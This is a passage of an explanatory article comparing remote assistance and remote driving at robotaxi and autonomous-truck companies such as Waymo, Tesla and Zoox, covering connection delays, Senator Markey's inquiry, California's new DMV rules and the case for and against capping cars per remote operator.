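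About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licenses. The rest work in Arizona and Michigan, including an Event Response Team that handles collisions, the police and towing. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for the American centers and 250 for the Philippine ones. The extra tenth of a second, one of Markey's objections to the overseas centers, hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds. His objection about licenses has more substance, because agents need to know the local traffic rules to judge whether a car may pass. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in these rules.

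### The exception at two miles per hour

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. But it has developed a tool for moving a stopped car out of the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

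At that speed, the car moves about 13 centimeters during a 150-millisecond delay before a command reaches it. The tool is much more limited than Baidu's cockpit but serves one of the same purposes. Waymo evidently expects that a car could stop in a dangerous place where advice would not be enough to move it.

In most other cases, someone has to go to the car. During the police response to a shooting in Austin in March 2026, an officer had to drive a Waymo out of the way. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), the officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, which is quick for a recovery but still occupied an officer during an emergency.

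### Tesla, Zoox and the other companies

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for the police or a field team. The car must be stationary when the operator starts, and Tesla's system must first check the connection and the car's condition. Before resorting to this, operators can give advice, change the car's path, restart its systems or nudge it a short distance forward or backward.

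Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does not allow remote driving. Its "TeleGuidance tacticians" assess a scene or suggest a path, and the car decides whether to follow it. The company tracks how busy the tacticians are and, when necessary, brings in more, transfers work to another center or makes fewer robotaxis available.

The delays below come from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which followed up with several of the companies.

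| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | Delay, one way unless noted |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it |
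| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Not given |

Aurora did not give a figure for the delay, but unlike Baidu and Pony.ai, it explained what happens when nobody answers. It requires that a missing reply not affect the truck's safety, and the truck would respond with a maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests would reveal little about its software, because the cars resolve most of them without an answer. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to a change in the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too, calling it a trade secret.

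Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent by March 2026. The company attributes the drop to software that is better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures are shares of all remote sessions, so they do not show whether the cars now need less help overall.

### What federal and Californian rules require

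The United States has no federal limit on the number of cars per remote employee. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, it has no federal standards for remote assistance of any kind. In May 2026, Gioino wrote that the country also had no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety, and that the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that would create one, was still a draft.

Federal officials can still set conditions for a single company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has granted Zoox an exemption that expressly allows TeleGuidance and adds requirements on training and reporting. Companies must also report certain crashes to the agency.

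In March 2026, Senator Markey announced plans for a bill on remote staff that would cover their location and qualifications, the delay between them and the cars, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The announcement does not mention an operator-to-vehicle ratio. It is unclear whether Markey has since introduced the bill.

States have gone further, and California adopted new rules in April 2026. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) distinguishes between two remote jobs. In its January draft of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a *remote driver* performs at least part of the real-time driving, and a *remote assistant* gives the car information or advice. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV changed both definitions to match the American industry's standard terms after companies objected to earlier wording.

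By these definitions, a Baidu operator who drives a car from a cockpit is a remote driver, and a Pony.ai employee who only gives guidance is a remote assistant. A Tesla operator may start a case as an assistant and finish it as a driver. Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify because an employee who makes a car move at a chosen steering angle is arguably doing part of the driving, though Waymo does not regard this as remote driving.

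The January draft also required a company to explain its remote operations in its *safety case*, the structured argument that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The explanation had to cover:

- what triggers a request for help, and how quickly staff respond
- what data the staff receive
- the average and maximum delay, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with it
- how the company trains its remote staff

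These items affect safety more directly than headcount does. But this part of the draft asked companies to describe their response times and delays without setting a maximum for either.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the testing rules' requirements on remote staff (sections 227.38 and 227.40) to cars in commercial service. It is unclear whether either section limits the number of cars per remote staff member.

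Waymo's figures make it very unlikely that California enforced a limit like China's before the new rules. Gioino puts the company's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars in December 2025. At a ratio of 1:3, those cars alone would need 267 to 334 people on duty, but Waymo had 70 worldwide two months later. That would have been too few even if half of the cars were parked.

California also monitors results by requiring companies to report "vehicle immobilizations", as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes. The January draft defined these as cases where a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. The Apollo Go cars that stopped on Wuhan's ring roads and had to wait for someone to move them would have counted under that definition. A company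 applying for its first commercial permit must also summarize its immobilizations from the previous 12 months.

The California DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speed if the reports are worrying, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It could in effect order a company to run fewer cars until its staff can cope, without setting a ratio in advance, though it would probably act only after cars had blocked roads.

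### The case for remote driving and the case for guidance

Remote driving is most useful when a car's software has failed or will not attempt the necessary maneuver. In the Austin case, a remote driver might have moved the car without taking up an officer's time. But that driver would have needed a good connection and a quick understanding of a chaotic scene, perhaps with police giving hand signals.

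Delay also limits remote driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. Motional's delay from the car is already 300 milliseconds, and the worst cases at Zoox and May Mobility are longer. To add remote driving safely to their existing systems, these companies would at least have to block it whenever the connection was slow.

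Remote guidance can work even when the answer comes late, but a wrong answer can still do harm. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. The incident casts doubt on those assurances and on the claim by Pony.ai's technology chief that guidance cannot cause an accident, although Pony.ai's software differs from Waymo's.

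Guidance can also leave a car blocking the road while it waits for an answer or for someone to move it. Letting operators drive remotely at very low speed reduces this problem and avoids much of the danger of full remote driving. Tesla's operators start from a standstill, so they never take over a moving car. If the video froze for two seconds at Tesla's maximum speed, the car would travel about 9 meters, compared with 33 meters at 60 km/h. A low speed limit therefore seems well worth having where remote driving is allowed. It would rule out the freeway rescue that Smith suspects took place in Wuhan but still let operators clear many blocked streets.

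### The case for and against a cap

A cap on cars per operator is easy to understand and fairly easy to inspect. An official can visit a remote center, count the operators on duty and compare the total with the number of cars in service. A cap also guarantees that a company has some spare staff before anything goes wrong. Without one, a company may keep too few people for rare emergencies, because the police and other road users bear much of the disruption when cars block the road.

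The San Francisco power cut shows why spare staff matter. If 800 to 1,000 cars had each needed one minute of advice at once, 70 agents would have taken 11 to 14 minutes to answer them all. With one agent for every three cars, every car would have had an answer within about three minutes. These times are hypothetical, and advice alone might not have got every car moving.

But a cap regulates only staffing, and a company could meet it with slow, badly trained operators. A limit on response time would address safety more directly. A city could require a company to answer, say, 99 percent of urgent requests within ten seconds, including on its busiest days. Zoox offers fewer cars when its staff are busy, which is a step in this direction, although it sets its own threshold. Officials would have to depend on the company's logs, however. They would also need to test how the company handles rare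 events, since it could meet the target all year except on a night when every car needs help.

The best rule would probably combine a response-time limit with a minimum number of trained people on call for large failures. A simple cap, such as one operator for every three vehicles, makes more sense while officials lack the data to set either number.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Both China and the United States have companies that use remote driving and companies that use remote guidance. Pony.ai describes a system much like Waymo's, while Tesla lets its operators do a limited version of the remote driving that Baidu's can do. In its letter, Waymo also groups companies from both countries together, contrasting its own approach with that of "other U.S. and Chinese companies".

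The two countries differ more clearly in their staffing rules. Shanghai limits the number of cars per operator, and no American equivalent is known. Even this difference is smaller in practice, because Pony.ai has reported about 20 cars per assistant despite China's national guideline.

Shanghai's limit on the number of cars per operator applies even to companies whose remote staff only give the cars guidance. To run its February 2026 fleet there, Waymo would need 3,000 operators on duty at the default ratio of 1:1, or 1,000 if the city approved 1:3. The draft of Shanghai's rules also required cars with nobody on board to support remote control. If the final version kept that clause, Waymo would have to add remote control, which it has deliberately left out apart from its 2 mph tool.
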